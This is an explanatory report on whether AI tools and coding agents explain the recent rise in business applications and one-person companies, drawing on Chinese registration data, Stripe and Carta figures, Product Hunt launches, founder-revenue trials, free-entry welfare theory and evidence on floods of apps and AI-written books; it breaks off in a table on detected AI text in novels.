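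AI agents are an unlikely cause of an increase in early 2023, because they could not yet do much of a company's daily work. ChatGPT could draft a business plan or website text, though, which may have persuaded some people to try starting a company. Agents are a more plausible explanation for the later growth. Axios' *Nasdaq sees AI behind solo founder boom* (2026) reports that applications from one-person firms rose more than 20% after early 2025, and that the Nasdaq Economic Institute links the rise to generative AI and coding agents. The timing is still weak evidence that AI caused the growth, because many other things changed in those years.

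Bena and colleagues are more optimistic about jobs than Palagashvili's figures suggest. Start-ups in exposed industries began with about 25% fewer employees, but so many more were founded that total employment in new firms rose 7%. However, the researchers could count staff only at start-ups listed in Crunchbase, an investor database of innovative companies, which are much more likely to hire than the average applicant for a tax number.

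### The evidence from China

The most detailed study of new companies and AI, *AI as "Co-founder"* (Cai, Gu and colleagues, 2025), uses the records and addresses of about 12.8 million firms registered in China between January 2021 and December 2024. It divides the country into 166,156 hexagons of roughly five square kilometres each and counts the new firms in each hexagon every quarter.

They then used old patents to identify where people were best placed to use AI. They classed a hexagon as having AI skills if anyone there had filed an AI patent between 2010 and 2019, which gave them 10,183 hexagons. They expected people who worked near AI engineers to understand the new tools sooner. ChatGPT was not officially available in mainland China, but many people reached it through foreign accounts, and Chinese companies soon released similar systems.

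The comparison subtracts the change in one place from the change in another. Suppose a hexagon with AI patents had 20 new firms a quarter before ChatGPT and 27 afterwards, while a hexagon without AI patents in the same city went from five to seven. The increases are seven and two, so the estimated effect is five new firms a quarter. Comparing places within one city removes the effect of anything that affected the whole city equally, such as a recession. The numbers in this example are invented, but Cai and colleagues found an effect close to five.

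Hexagons with AI patents each gained about five more firms a quarter than hexagons without them. Together, that is about 51,000 firms a quarter, or 6.0% of all new firms in China after ChatGPT's release. Small firms account for the whole gain, since these hexagons gained about 7.7 small firms a quarter and lost about 3.1 large ones, relative to the others. The increases were largest in retail, business services and other fields that apply AI, while construction and manufacturing had little or no increase.

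A firm counts as small here if its registered capital, the amount its owners commit to the business, is under one million yuan, regardless of how many people it employs. The data exclude individual business households, the simple legal form that many Chinese shopkeepers and sole traders use. The study therefore cannot show how many of the new firms are one-person companies.

The mix of founders did change. In hexagons with AI patents, the share of founders who had started another firm in the previous three years fell by 0.4 percentage points, from an average of 27.5%. Among small firms it fell by 2.5 points. Cai and colleagues take this as a sign that AI gives beginners some of the know-how that experienced founders already have. Founding teams also shrank very slightly. The average new firm listed about two executives, and the estimated effect is one fewer executive for every 62 firms.

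The estimate of 51,000 is uncertain because it depends heavily on a few very busy hexagons. When Cai and colleagues limited the weight of extreme values, the gain fell from five firms to between 2.5 and 3.7. At the lower figure, AI would explain about 3% of new firms.

A second difficulty is that the study counts firms instead of measuring percentage growth. Hexagons with AI patents tend to be busy districts in large cities. Small firms rose from 34% to 51% of all registrations in China after ChatGPT's release. A nationwide shift like that would add more small firms to a busy district than to a quiet suburb, even if AI had nothing to do with it. Cai and colleagues tested their method by labelling random hexagons as AI areas and found an effect close to zero. This test doesn't rule out the problem, because hexagons chosen at random are mostly not busy districts.

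One possible cause of such a shift is a change in the law on registered capital. China's revised company law, in force since July 2024, requires owners of most limited companies to pay in the capital they promise within five years. Before that, a founder could promise ten million yuan and put off paying for decades. The new rule gave founders across China a reason to promise less, which would make more companies count as small. The rise began more than a year before the law took effect, so the law cannot explain the first part, but it may have added to the later part.

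Subsidies are another possible explanation. During 2023, Beijing, Shanghai, Shenzhen, Hangzhou and Chengdu introduced support for cloud computing and digital start-ups. Comparing areas within the same city removes the effect of a citywide subsidy, but not of one reserved for tenants of a technology park, where AI patents are also common. The estimate is still four extra firms per hexagon when Beijing, Shanghai and Guangdong province, which includes Shenzhen, are excluded. Most official support for one-person companies came after the data end in December 2024, so it can't explain these results. But it will make newer Chinese figures harder to interpret, since a founder may register a company mainly to get free office space or computing credits.

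### Who is starting alone

Experienced people may gain more from AI than beginners. *AI and Returns to Experience in Entrepreneurship* (Yan and Zhou, 2026) studies the careers of LinkedIn members after 2012, when an earlier generation of AI advanced rapidly. That wave had almost no effect on how many people in exposed industries started companies. But among people with research experience, high exposure raised the yearly chance of founding one by 58%, and the effect was strongest for those with 5 to 14 years of expertise. AI in 2012 was a tool for specialists, so it could not help a hairdresser write an app as today's agents can. Still, Claire Vo credits her contacts and reputation in her account of ChatPRD, which fits the older pattern.

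Bena and colleagues also find that knowledge of a field matters. Founders in AI-exposed industries were more likely than others to have worked in occupations where AI can do many of the tasks. They described themselves more in terms of technical skills and less in terms of raising money and making deals. More of the new start-ups were in regions with little venture capital.

Two private companies, Carta and Stripe, publish widely quoted figures about people who start businesses alone, but the figures measure different things. Carta, which keeps records of who owns shares in start-ups, reported in 2025 that solo founders had started about 36% of the new companies on its system in the first half of that year, up from about 24% in 2019. Stripe's research team studies "solopreneurs", whose businesses have no employees. Noahpinion's *Will AI make companies outsource more, or less?* quotes Stripe's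 finding that solopreneurs have increased since 2008, both in number and as a share of new businesses.

The two measures needn't agree, because a solo founder can employ 40 people and two partners can run a business with no employees. Carta and Stripe also have different customers. People mostly need Carta when they have shares to divide among founders, staff and investors. An owner with no cofounders, staff or investors can keep the share register on a sheet of paper, so Carta's records probably miss many one-person companies. Stripe's registration service, Atlas, attracts people who want to sell online quickly, and many of them work alone.

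Stripe earns more from Atlas and payment fees when more people decide they can start a company alone. Its figures may still be right, but this incentive is a reason to prefer government data where both exist. However, the government data are not fully comparable before and after 2022. Until then, according to Asia Times, the Census Bureau assumed that any business above a certain revenue must have employees, and reclassified owners who had reported none. Part of the apparent growth in high-earning solo businesses since 2022 may come from the end of that practice.

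### Other explanations for the rise

AI can't explain the whole increase in business applications, and the strongest alternative explanation is the boom that started during the pandemic. Applications averaged about 292,000 a month in 2018 and 2019. Gallacher's sector figures add up to about 419,000 in October 2022, the last month before ChatGPT came out, and about 478,000 in March 2026, so roughly two-thirds of the increase came before ChatGPT.

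AI is a more plausible explanation for the later growth in applications. The four sectors Palagashvili identifies as exposed to AI made up about a fifth of applications in October 2022 but about half of the growth from then until March 2026. Professional services alone contributed about 24,000 of the 59,000 extra applications a month.

Remote work could explain some of that half. Davis pointed out that the sectors with the most AI use are mostly those where people began working from home in 2020. A company used to dealing with its accountant by video call may not mind whether the accountant is an employee, and Palagashvili agreed that remote work had made the change easier. In Gallacher's data for 83 industries, the AI-exposed ones were already growing faster during the pandemic. But remote work alone doesn't easily explain why the sectors diverged in 2024, four years after offices closed,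 unless people took that long to leave their jobs.

Weak hiring is harder to rule out as an explanation for the growth in solo self-employment. Palagashvili testified that job advertisements in the most AI-exposed occupations peaked in spring 2022 and were falling before ChatGPT's release. Solo self-employment grew in the same kinds of occupation. A graduate who can't find a marketing job may register as a freelance marketer, and the household survey does not record whether people become self-employed by choice or because they can't find a job. Duprey suggests that some people who still have jobs feel insecure and set up a second source of income. US unemployment was only 4.1% in October 2026, but consumer confidence was at a level usually seen in recessions.

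Bena and colleagues found little sign that people start companies because their job prospects are bad. The founders they studied came from employers that were adding staff, and did not seem to take a pay cut when they left. But they could match LinkedIn profiles for the founders of only about a third of their Crunchbase start-ups, and Crunchbase is unlikely to include a laid-off copywriter who registers a one-person company.

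Gupta, Qian and colleagues (2026) found in *Generative AI and Entrepreneurship* that start-ups highly exposed to AI cut staff within two quarters of ChatGPT's release, mostly in junior roles. The workers who lost their jobs were unemployed for longer and moved to lower-paid work. If some of them became self-employed, AI would have led to new businesses by removing jobs rather than by making companies cheap to run. Both effects would look the same in the business application figures.

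Tax and insurance rules also favour working alone. Stripe's researchers mention the health insurance exchanges created under President Obama, a deduction for business income and a simpler deduction for home offices. These may help explain the slow rise since 2008, but all three existed by 2018, so they don't easily explain a sudden split between sectors in 2024.

The remaining suspicion is that some applications are fraudulent, since a tax number is free and can help someone open a bank account for a company that does nothing. There is some evidence against this. Since May 2019, the tax authority has required a named person's social security or taxpayer number on each application, so that nobody can use one company's tax number to obtain others. Palagashvili also cited work by the Economic Innovation Group, a research organisation, which found that applications without signs of hiring closely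 track the later number of businesses that report income but have no employees. Fake companies would be unlikely to report income. But those records arrive about three years late, so they don't yet cover the surge of 2025 and 2026.

Payment records could provide a faster check, because a company that exists only on paper seldom has paying customers. Stripe has such records, but it screens out suspected fraudsters before they can take payments. A low fraud rate among its customers therefore would not show how common fraud is among people who apply for a tax number and never open a Stripe account.

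Retail applications fell by nearly 30% in February 2026, from about 109,000 the month before to 77,000, which was more than the entire fall in the national total. By June they had risen to 97,000, and retail accounted for more than half of the national increase since February. Ordinary shopkeepers don't usually change their plans that quickly. Large batches of applications from online sellers, or from agencies that register companies for them, could produce such swings, whether or not the businesses were genuine. The Census Bureau's releases for those months don't explain the swings.

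## How do one-person companies fare?

A business application shows that someone meant to start a company, but not whether it ever earned anything. Launch records, payment data and field experiments provide partial evidence on the earnings of solo founders. The most successful solo founders are earning more than their predecessors did, while the typical new solo company is earning less.

### The case for starting alone

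AI may be most helpful to people who could not have started a company before. A school cook with a better way to plan meals around allergies used to need savings to pay a programmer, a co-founder who could write code, or an investor willing to back a beginner. According to 凤凰网, Stripe's chief economist, Ernie Tedeschi, says that people without business contacts or special experience often didn't know how to turn an idea into a company, and that AI is now a natural business partner for them. The cook can build a first version over a few weekends, show it to other schools, and drop it if nobody wants it, without first selling a share of the company.

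An experiment at Procter & Gamble supports part of this argument. In *The Cybernetic Teammate*, 791 professionals worked on real product problems, alone or with a colleague, and with or without AI. People working alone with AI did as well as pairs without it. However, they were developing ideas for a company that already had customers, so the experiment tested only part of a founder's job.

Online payments also let a tiny company sell abroad immediately. Carey (2026) found in *Solo founding is at an all-time high* that, among solo founders who used Stripe Atlas, the top tenth by revenue sold to an average of ten countries in their first month. A solo founder who takes no outside money keeps all the profit.

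### Solo launches on Product Hunt

*Generative AI Fuels Solo Entrepreneurship, but Teams Still Lead at the Top* (Kim, Kang and Song, 2026) studies 160,143 launches between April 2020 and July 2025 on Product Hunt, a website where people present new apps and other digital products to enthusiasts, developers and investors. The researchers counted a launch as solo if its page listed one maker and as a team's otherwise. Many launches are side projects that never become registered companies, so the data include attempts that business registers miss.

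Launches rose 40%, from 29,326 in 2022 to 41,169 in 2023, and kept growing. Kim and colleagues compared the growth of solo and team launches to allow for changes that affected both. By 2025, the number of solo launches per team launch was nearly 90% higher than in 2022.

Most of that gap opened in 2025. Solo launches had gained about 10% on team launches by 2023, 23% by 2024 and 86% by 2025. They had also gained about 11% between 2021 and 2022, before ChatGPT existed, which Kim and colleagues attribute mainly to three unusual months in 2021. The 2023 gain is therefore no larger than an ordinary fluctuation, but the 2025 gain is far larger. The timing fits coding agents better than the first version of ChatGPT, although something else may have drawn individuals to the site in 2025.

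The share of solo makers rose most in categories where teams had been common, such as financial technology and subscription software. An AI substitute for a co-founder should matter most in those categories, but the solo share also had the most room to rise there.

Few of the new solo makers posted an update on Product Hunt within a year of launching. Kim and colleagues call a launch with no such update "one-shot." The one-shot share of solo launches rose from 95.1% to 97%, more than twice the increase for teams. This measure overstates how many people gave up, because it includes makers who keep improving an app but never post it on Product Hunt again.

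Solo products also became more unusual, judging by how few other products launched the same day had the same combination of descriptive tags. The increase was about 4% larger for solo makers than for teams. A rare set of tags is weak evidence of an original product, but it is consistent with people trying things they would not have tried before.

Product Hunt ranks each day's launches by votes, comments and other activity. Before ChatGPT's release, teams made about a fifth of all launches but 50% of the daily top ten, so a team's launch was nearly four times as likely as a solo one to reach the top ten. After the release, teams' share of the top ten rose to 53%, and the gains went mostly to teams of four or more. In a separate calculation by team size, solo makers' share fell from 49% to 45%.

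Teams' share of all launches fell, but it is unclear by how much. The paper's text gives a drop of two percentage points, while a table in its appendix gives 15. The two-point figure is probably closer, because the table starts from a team share of 34%, while the paper's monthly counts put that starting share at about 21%.

The ranking measures how much visitors liked a product on launch day, not whether it later made money. A team of six has more friends to ask for votes and more people to answer comments than a solo maker, which can raise its ranking even if the product is no better. Teams had that advantage before ChatGPT too, so it explains their gain only if it matters more when many products launch on the same day. If launches double, the average launch is half as likely to reach the top ten, so solo makers could be producing many more good products than before and still lose ground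 to teams in the ranking.

### What solo founders earn

Carey's analysis of payment records covers people who started a company through Atlas without co-founders. Such founders formed 63% of the corporations Atlas registered in the second quarter of 2026, up to the time of writing. The median solo company started in 2025 earned 23% less revenue in its first six months than the median one from 2024, while revenue at the top tenth rose 19%. Solo founders in the top tenth earned about 34 times as much as the median founder four years ago and 61 times as much by 2025. If the one-year changes use the same measure, the ratio was about 39 in 2024, so most of the increase happened in a single year.

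The median can fall even if no founder does worse. Suppose 1,000 solo companies start one year, and the next year 1,000 equally good ones start along with 500 weekend experiments that earn almost nothing. The experiments fill the bottom 500 places, so the median company is now one that would have ranked about 250th from the bottom the year before. But the experiments would also lower the revenue needed to reach the top tenth, which would now include 150 companies instead of 100. Revenue at the top rose, so weekend experiments cannot be the whole explanation, and the best solo companies probably did earn more.

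Other Stripe figures show growth at the top. Carey reports that a third more solo businesses earn over $100,000 a year than in 2022. 凤凰网 cites a Stripe analysis in which the number of solo businesses with revenue above $1 million doubled between 2023 and 2025, and the number above $10 million tripled. Tedeschi, Rama and Cruickshank (2026), in *The age of the solopreneur*, caution that Stripe can't tell at sign-up whether a business has employees, so the counts depend on how Stripe identifies solo businesses later. In its annual letter, Stripe describes fast- and slow-growing businesses of all kinds pulling further apart in 2025, so the gap is not unique to people working alone.

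Carey also compared top solo founders with typical ones, using companies formed in 2022 and 2023 that had at least two years of revenue data.

| | Median solo founder | Top tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Countries sold to in the first month | 3 | 10 |
| Countries outside the US sold to by month 24 | 6 | 40 |
| Share of revenue from outside the home market | 2% | 51% |
| First-month customers who returned the next month | 8% | Nearly 30% |

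These differences don't show what makes a company succeed. The number of countries a company sells to partly reflects how many customers it has, since a company with five customers can't sell to ten countries. Some of the top founders live outside the United States and sell mainly to Americans, which counts as foreign revenue. The sample also leaves out companies that closed early, which might have tried the same things.

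Solo companies took in more revenue than multi-founder companies at first, but after two years the top tenth of multi-founder companies took in 53% more than the top tenth of solo ones, even after accounting for outside funding. Among companies that had raised no outside funding, the gap at the 99th percentile was only 5%.

Those comparisons are per company, not per founder. If a solo company makes a profit of $100,000 and a two-founder company makes $153,000, an equal split gives each of the two founders $76,500. A founder could therefore earn more by starting alone, even when the team builds the larger business.

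### Experiments on founders who use AI

Stripe's customers choose how to use AI, so their results can't show how much AI helped. *Mapping AI into Production* (Kim, Kim and Koning, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 515 young companies in an online start-up programme at INSEAD, a business school. According to Buteau's summary of the paper, just over half already had customers and about a third had revenue.

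Every company received about $25,000 in AI credits and software, and the same weekly technical lessons. The treatment and control groups differed in what they studied in a weekly one-hour workshop. The 255 companies in the treatment group studied how other firms had reorganised their work around AI, such as Gamma, where a single product manager could release new features continuously without an engineering team. The 260 companies in the control group studied standard topics, such as how to define a target customer.

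| Outcome | Treatment group compared with control group |
|---|---|
| Ways of using AI | 44% more |
| Tasks completed | 12% more |
| Chance of gaining paying customers | 18% higher |
| Revenue | 1.9 times as much |
| Outside investment sought | 39.5% less, or about $220,000 |
| Demand for labour | No change |

Both groups had the same AI tools, so the trial measures the value of knowing where to use AI rather than of having it. It did not test solo founders specifically. The treated companies did more internal work, such as building the product and planning finances, but no more customer interviews or investor pitches than the control group.

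The gains in revenue and investment were largest at the 90th percentile and above. But as thinkingaides points out in *The Mapping Problem*, founders with technical backgrounds did not benefit more than others, and neither did companies that had made more progress beforehand. So the organisers would have had trouble predicting which companies would gain the most.

The revenue result is large but covers only ten weeks, and many of the companies started from almost nothing. *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, describes one that went from no revenue to $40,000 during the programme, with four customers. A few companies like that can raise an average a lot. The figures for labour and capital reflect what founders expected to need, not what they later hired or raised, according to the trial's preregistered plan, *AI and Early Stage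 Venture Formation* (2025). The plan made survival six months after the programme one of the trial's main outcomes, and revenue a secondary one.

An earlier trial, with an older AI model and very different businesses, was less encouraging. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) reports on 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs, a random group of whom got access to a business adviser built on GPT-4. On average, the adviser had no clear effect on revenue or profit. According to the journal version, owners whose businesses had been doing badly did nearly 10% worse with it, while those who had been doing well may have gained more than 15%.

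### Why the gains are uneven

The Kenyan owners asked the AI similar questions and received similar advice, but they chose to follow different parts of it. A shopkeeper whose AI adviser suggests cutting prices, advertising more and finding a cheaper supplier has to know which of the three the shop can afford. Someone who already runs a good business is more likely to choose well, while a struggling owner may act quickly on the wrong suggestion. This would also help explain why technical skill made no difference at INSEAD, since a founder who can code doesn't necessarily know what customers need.

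A solo company's earnings also depend on what it sells. *AI-Native Firms* (Kim and Koning, 2026) finds that building AI into the product is one of the main ways start-ups do more knowledge work without a large staff. A bookkeeper who uses AI to work faster can take on more clients only until checking the accounts fills the day, while one who sells software that does the accounts can serve thousands, if the software needs little checking. In Carey's data, solo companies whose products depend on AI earned almost twice as much after two years as other solo companies. They earned more from about the middle of the distribution up to the 95th percentile, but not at the 99th, so a few very successful companies do not explain the difference.

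Finding customers remains expensive, so companies save money by keeping the ones they have. Suppose two companies each start with 100 customers and spend $30 on advertising to gain a new one. A company that keeps 30 of them the next month must spend $2,100 to replace the rest, while one that keeps only eight must spend $2,760, and a similar amount every month after that. Part of the retention gap in Carey's data may come from subscriptions, which top founders used more often and which renew unless the customer cancels.

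Successful ideas are also easier to copy, as Troy Johnston fears will happen to the credit card app. Polsia's founder warns in *Solo founders are 63% of new startups in 2026*, a founders' newsletter, that someone who automates more of the work will copy a good idea and beat its inventor on speed and price. Polsia sells that kind of automation, so its founder has a reason to say this. But Kim and colleagues also found that the early gains in distinctiveness faded, and they suggest that people using the same AI tools may drift towards similar products.

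Funding might explain some of the teams' lead. According to Carta's *Solo Founders Report 2025*, solo founders started 30% of the new companies Carta recorded in 2024 but received only 14.7% of the cash that start-ups raised that year in rounds that set a share price. Investors may prefer teams, or solo founders may ask for less. Carta finds that solo founders tend to hire their first employee sooner than teams do, so many who start alone don't intend to stay alone. Small teams may gain from AI too. The study by Gupta and colleagues, described by UNC Kenan-Flagler, covers nearly 95,000 US start-ups founded between 2018 and 2021 and finds that AI let them raise money and reach important milestones with fewer workers.

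### Whether more failures are a bad sign

A rise in failures can be good news if each one is cheap. Suppose one app idea in 20 succeeds, a successful app earns $60,000, and testing an idea costs $5,000. The average test earns only $3,000, so hardly anyone would try. If AI cuts the cost to $1,000 and 20 people each test an idea, they spend $20,000 in total. On average 19 of them fail, but the group ends up $40,000 ahead. If imitators quickly cut the successful app's earnings to $15,000, the group loses $5,000 instead.

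The $1,000 leaves out the founder's time, which can be the largest cost, and the effort customers spend sorting through the extra products. A founder learns about an idea from a failed launch only if the launch tested it. If 15 people saw an app and nobody bought it, the founder has learned that advertising is difficult, but not much about whether people want the app.

Company statistics can also make founders look less successful than they are. Marc Lou, whom Carey quotes, has founded 34 companies alone. If someone starts ten companies in a year, closes nine that earned nothing and makes $50,000 from the tenth, the median company earns nothing but the founder makes a living. The Product Hunt study tracks updates to each product but doesn't follow makers to their later products, so it can't show whether people who abandoned one idea did better with the next.

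Economists have long argued that business failures help an economy because workers and equipment move to better firms. Cai and colleagues cite research that found this process to be a major source of productivity growth. When a solo company that rents its AI model closes, it frees up little besides the owner's time. The benefit therefore depends more on what the owner does next, such as trying a better idea or taking a job.

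### The one-person billion-dollar company

In 2024, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he and other technology executives had a betting pool on the year the first one-person billion-dollar company would appear. Fortune (2024) took this to mean a company that investors value at $1 billion before its founder has hired anyone.

In April 2026, the New York Times profiled Medvi, a Los Angeles company that sells weight-loss drugs online, and several publications treated it as fulfilling Altman's prediction. Medvi had $401 million in sales in 2025 and was on course for $1.8 billion in 2026, according to Moneywise's *A $1.8 billion AI startup with just 2 employees* (2026). Its only employees were its founder, Matthew Gallagher, and his brother. Hims & Hers, which also sells treatment online, had 2,442 employees and $2.4 billion in revenue, according to PYMNTS's *The One-Person Billion-Dollar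 Company Is Here*.

The $1.8 billion is a forecast of sales, not a valuation. Medvi pays two companies, CareValidate and OpenLoop Health, to help with doctors, pharmacies and shipping. In Coase's terms, Medvi has a very narrow boundary for a company with such large sales. Dividing its revenue by its two employees is therefore a poor way to measure how much work AI has replaced, because its suppliers do much of the work. Problems at those suppliers can also affect Medvi. In April 2026, Axios reported that OpenLoop faced two lawsuits.

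Some of Medvi's early marketing was misleading. Gallagher acknowledged that its first website used AI-generated photos and before-and-after weight-loss pictures with swapped faces, according to Drug Discovery and Development. A doctor listed on the site told the news outlet Futurism that he had no connection with the company. Forrester's *Beware The Magical Two-Person, $1 Billion AI-Driven Startup* also describes a warning letter from the US Food and Drug Administration, which objected that Medvi presented itself as the maker of the drugs and claimed, without approval, that they were equivalent to brand-name versions. AI may have helped Medvi sell faster, but these methods make its sales a poor guide to what an honest two-person company could achieve.

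Polsia is closer to Altman's description, since its founder says it has no employees, but its valuation is $250 million, a quarter of the $1 billion Altman described. That valuation is about 25 times its annual run rate of $10 million. At the same multiple, a solo company with a run rate of $40 million would be worth $1 billion on paper, so it could meet the terms of Altman's bet long before it earned close to that much. But investors who accept such a high multiple are assuming that sales will keep growing for years, and the founder's warning about faster, cheaper copies applies to Polsia too.

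## When does cheap entry help customers, and when does it flood the market?

A founder whose app attracts cheap copies loses money, but the app's customers gain if a copy costs less or suits them better. If the copies are much the same, customers mostly get a longer list to search. Economists studied this difference in the 1970s and 1980s by asking whether the number of firms that can survive in a market is also the number that serves it best.

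### When new firms take customers from old ones

Suppose a village has two hairdressers, each with 150 customers, and a third opens. It wins 100 customers, nearly all of whom already had a hairdresser. The new owner counts the income from all 100 as a gain. The village gains a little from lower prices and shorter waits, but it also pays for a third set of chairs and basins.

Mankiw and Whinston (1986), in *Free entry and social inefficiency*, call this business stealing and show that it tends to bring in too many firms. They define welfare as the total that customers and firms gain. If N firms are already in the market, one more changes welfare by roughly

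the new firm's profit + N × (price − cost of one more sale) × the change in each firm's sales

The last factor is negative when a newcomer takes sales from existing firms. Under free entry, the last newcomer's profit is about zero, so only the negative part remains and the last firms to enter reduce the total. This argument applies only when the price is above the cost of one more sale. If the two are equal, losing a sale doesn't reduce a firm's profit, and free entry brings in the right number of firms.

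The excess can be large. In one of their examples, seven firms enter a market where three would be best, and 26 enter where eight would be best. The harm is proportionally smaller, at 7.8% of the most the market could yield in the first case and 3.8% in the second.

The hypothetical town with 1,200 bookkeeping clients has the same problem. Free entry gave it six firms, but three would minimize its total cost. In Salop's model, each client's inconvenience from using a firm that isn't next door averages $150 divided by the number of firms. With three firms, the town bears $60,000 in fixed costs and $60,000 in inconvenience. With six, fixed costs rise to $120,000 and inconvenience falls to $30,000, so the total is $30,000 higher. If the fixed cost per firm falls from $20,000 to $5,000, twelve firms enter when six would be best, but the waste falls to $15,000.

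Having too many firms in this sense can still be good for customers. With six bookkeepers instead of three, the average client pays $100 less and avoids inconvenience worth $25. Together, the clients gain $150,000 and the firms lose $180,000 in profit. Someone who cares more about clients than bookkeepers' profits might well prefer six.

Entry can also be too low, because new firms don't capture the full value of the variety they add. If nobody makes a menu planner for school kitchens with many allergies, a cook who builds one can charge other cooks only part of what it is worth to them. Some useful products therefore never appear, because their makers could not cover their costs. Mankiw and Whinston show that this effect can outweigh business stealing, so that free entry brings in too few firms. Which effect is larger depends on how customers value variety and how firms compete. Amir, De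 Castro and Koutsougeras (2014), in *Free entry versus socially optimal entry*, add that entry is also too low when newcomers bring business to existing firms, as a second restaurant might on a quiet street.

Measuring whether entry does more good than harm is hard because it requires putting a value on variety. In *Free Entry and Social Inefficiency in Radio Broadcasting* (1999), Steven Berry and Joel Waldfogel studied 135 US metropolitan markets. Counting only the effects on stations and advertisers, they estimated that free entry wasted 45% of the industry's revenue. But the number of stations would be right if an extra hour of programming were worth about 15 cents to a listener.

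### When starting costs almost nothing

Cheaper entry should reduce the waste, since each surplus firm costs less to set up. Mankiw and Whinston prove that this happens if competition pushes prices down towards costs as the number of firms grows. The number of surplus firms can then grow without limit while the waste shrinks towards zero.

The proof fails if the profit in a market stays the same however many firms share it. Suppose a market yields $1 million of profit a year before entry costs, and each firm must spend $50,000 a year to take part. The market can support 20 firms. If AI agents cut that cost to $500, it can support 2,000 firms, but total spending on entry is still $1 million. The saving has all gone to 1,980 more firms, and customers are better off only if those firms offer something new or cheaper.

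Few markets have a fixed pool of revenue, but some come close. A subscription service that divides part of its readers' or listeners' monthly fees among creators doesn't collect more just because someone uploads another thousand titles. Ordinary markets can also move toward a fixed pool if firms avoid cutting prices and, as in the bookkeeping example, put their savings on software into advertising.

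### How buyers find the good products

Suppose a market grows from 20 products to 2,000, and the number of good ones doubles from five to ten. A buyer who tries products at random now needs about 200 attempts to find a good one, up from four.

Few customers shop at random, so the effect of cheap entry depends on how well products are filtered first. If a review system passes nine of the ten good products and 1% of the bad ones, customers see a list of 29, of which nearly a third are good, compared with a quarter in the original market. If it passes 10% of the bad ones, the list has 208 products and only one in 23 is good. When good products are rare, a small rise in the share of bad ones that pass the filter makes the list much worse.

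Sellers react to poor sorting too. In 1970 the economist George Akerlof described a market for used cars in which sellers know which cars are bad ("lemons") and buyers don't. Buyers offer a price based on the average car, so owners of good cars refuse to sell, and the average gets worse.

The same could happen to software. Suppose a good bookkeeping app is worth $100 a year to a customer and costs $40 to provide, while a bad one is worth nothing and costs almost nothing. If half the apps are good, a customer who can't tell them apart will pay up to $50, and the good ones survive. If fewer than 40% are good, customers will pay less than $40, the makers of good apps leave, and soon only bad apps remain. Cheap entry makes this more likely if AI lowers the cost of bad apps more than the cost of good ones, which also need testing and someone who understands tax. Akerlof suggested guarantees, brand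 names and licences as ways to prevent this.

Even honest sellers with decent products can do harm by sending too many messages. Shahidi and colleagues give the example of job applications. Suppose 100 people each spent an hour writing to an employer, who read each letter for three minutes. Now AI writes the letters and 1,000 people apply. Reading them takes the employer 50 hours instead of five, and no applicant pays for that time. Economists call this congestion. Shahidi and colleagues cite evidence that algorithmic help with application essays raised people's chances of being hired, so each applicant has good reason to use it, even though employers may end up making worse choices.

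A tailored cover letter used to show that the applicant wanted the job enough to spend an hour on it. Once anyone can produce one in seconds, it no longer shows that, and a polished website loses its value as evidence for the same reason.

### New apps

App stores are the clearest case of a flood. New apps in Apple's App Store fell to a low of about 420,000 in 2022, then rose to about 600,000 in 2025 and almost 560,000 in the first half of 2026 alone, according to Sensor Tower figures reported by TechSpot (2026). The pace was still increasing in the spring. Tilley (2026) puts the first quarter at 235,800, which leaves about 324,000 for the second.

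Mendes (2026) reports in *App Store added nearly as many new apps in H1 2026* that new releases doubled in the first half of 2026 while downloads rose 2%. If new apps kept the same share of all downloads, the average new app got about half as many as a year earlier. This fits business stealing better than a gain in variety, but downloads are a crude measure of how much customers benefit. An app that 300 choir directors use every week adds almost nothing to the total, and a customer who replaces a poor app with a good one adds a single download.

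The numbers are also less unusual than they look, because 2026 is on course for roughly the same number of new apps as 2016, well before AI could write one. Appfigures' *The App Store Just Logged Its Biggest Release Year* (2025) reports more than a million new apps in 2016 and 474,000 in 2018, although the two firms count differently. The App Store survived the 2016 peak, but many of the apps released that year presumably found no users.

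A flood of new apps can make honest developers wait longer for approval. Mobilegamer.biz's *App Store review times are being dragged down* (2026) reports that several small and mid-sized game studios, all anonymous, had seen Apple's approvals stretch from a day or two to several weeks in some cases, but had not seen the same slowdown at Google's store. *App store growth surges as AI tools fuel new wave* (2026) gives year-on-year growth for part of April 2026 of 104% across both stores and 89% on Apple's alone, so Google's must have grown faster. A flood of apps therefore does not have to cause a queue, and how a store organises its reviews seems to matter a great deal.

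### Books, pictures and music

Books offer better evidence because researchers can estimate which ones AI wrote and see what happened to the others. Reimers and Waldfogel (2026), in *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, found that monthly releases of English-language e-books on Amazon rose from about 100,000 in 2022 to more than 300,000 in late 2025, and that monthly releases of travel books rose ninefold. According to FlowingData, Amazon said its own figures did not show that much growth, but would not share them.

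Reimers and Waldfogel ran 1,000-word previews of about 48,000 books through Pangram, an AI-text detector. The share in which it detected AI text rose from almost nothing in 2022 to more than 60% during 2025. Detectors make mistakes, but when Jabarian and Imas (2025) compared several in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, only Pangram met a strict 0.5% limit on false alarms without losing accuracy.

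Readers liked the AI books less. After adjusting for category and month, Reimers and Waldfogel found that these books received 61% fewer ratings, which they used as a proxy for sales, and about 0.2 fewer stars on average. Much of this gap arises because authors who had sold little before were the most likely to use AI. Among books by the same author, the gap was only 35% to 40% as large. The gap also narrowed between 2023 and 2025.

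The extra books did not improve the 200 most popular releases in each category each month, but they did improve the middle of the market below them. Reimers and Waldfogel estimate that AI books raised the value readers got from new releases by 0.4% in 2023 and 7.2% in 2025. With other assumptions about how closely books substitute for one another, the 2025 figure ranges from 3.2% to 9.8%.

The first version of Reimers and Waldfogel's paper, in January 2026, put the possible long-run gain at a quarter to a half. It compared book production before and after AI, while the later calculation removes the AI books from each year's list and measures what readers would lose. The newest version, *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products*, simply calls the gain modest.

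Even the modest figure omits the time readers spend rejecting bad books. This kind of demand model assumes that readers know about every book and choose the one they like best, so a longer list can never make them worse off. Conversable Economist's *How is AI affecting the quantity and quality of new books* (2026) says that more middling books are a modest gain if people can easily ignore the poor ones. Star ratings probably make that easy for mystery novels. It may be harder for travel guides, because readers may discover that a bus timetable was invented only when they try to use it.

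Authors stand to lose more than readers. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues, 2026) analyzes the full text and daily sales of 14,419 self-published genre novels released on Amazon from January 2023 to March 2026.

| Share of each book that the detector flagged as AI | Share of titles | Share of sales | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 71.7% | 72.5% |
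| Up to 25% | 17.1% | 16.2% | 16.2% |
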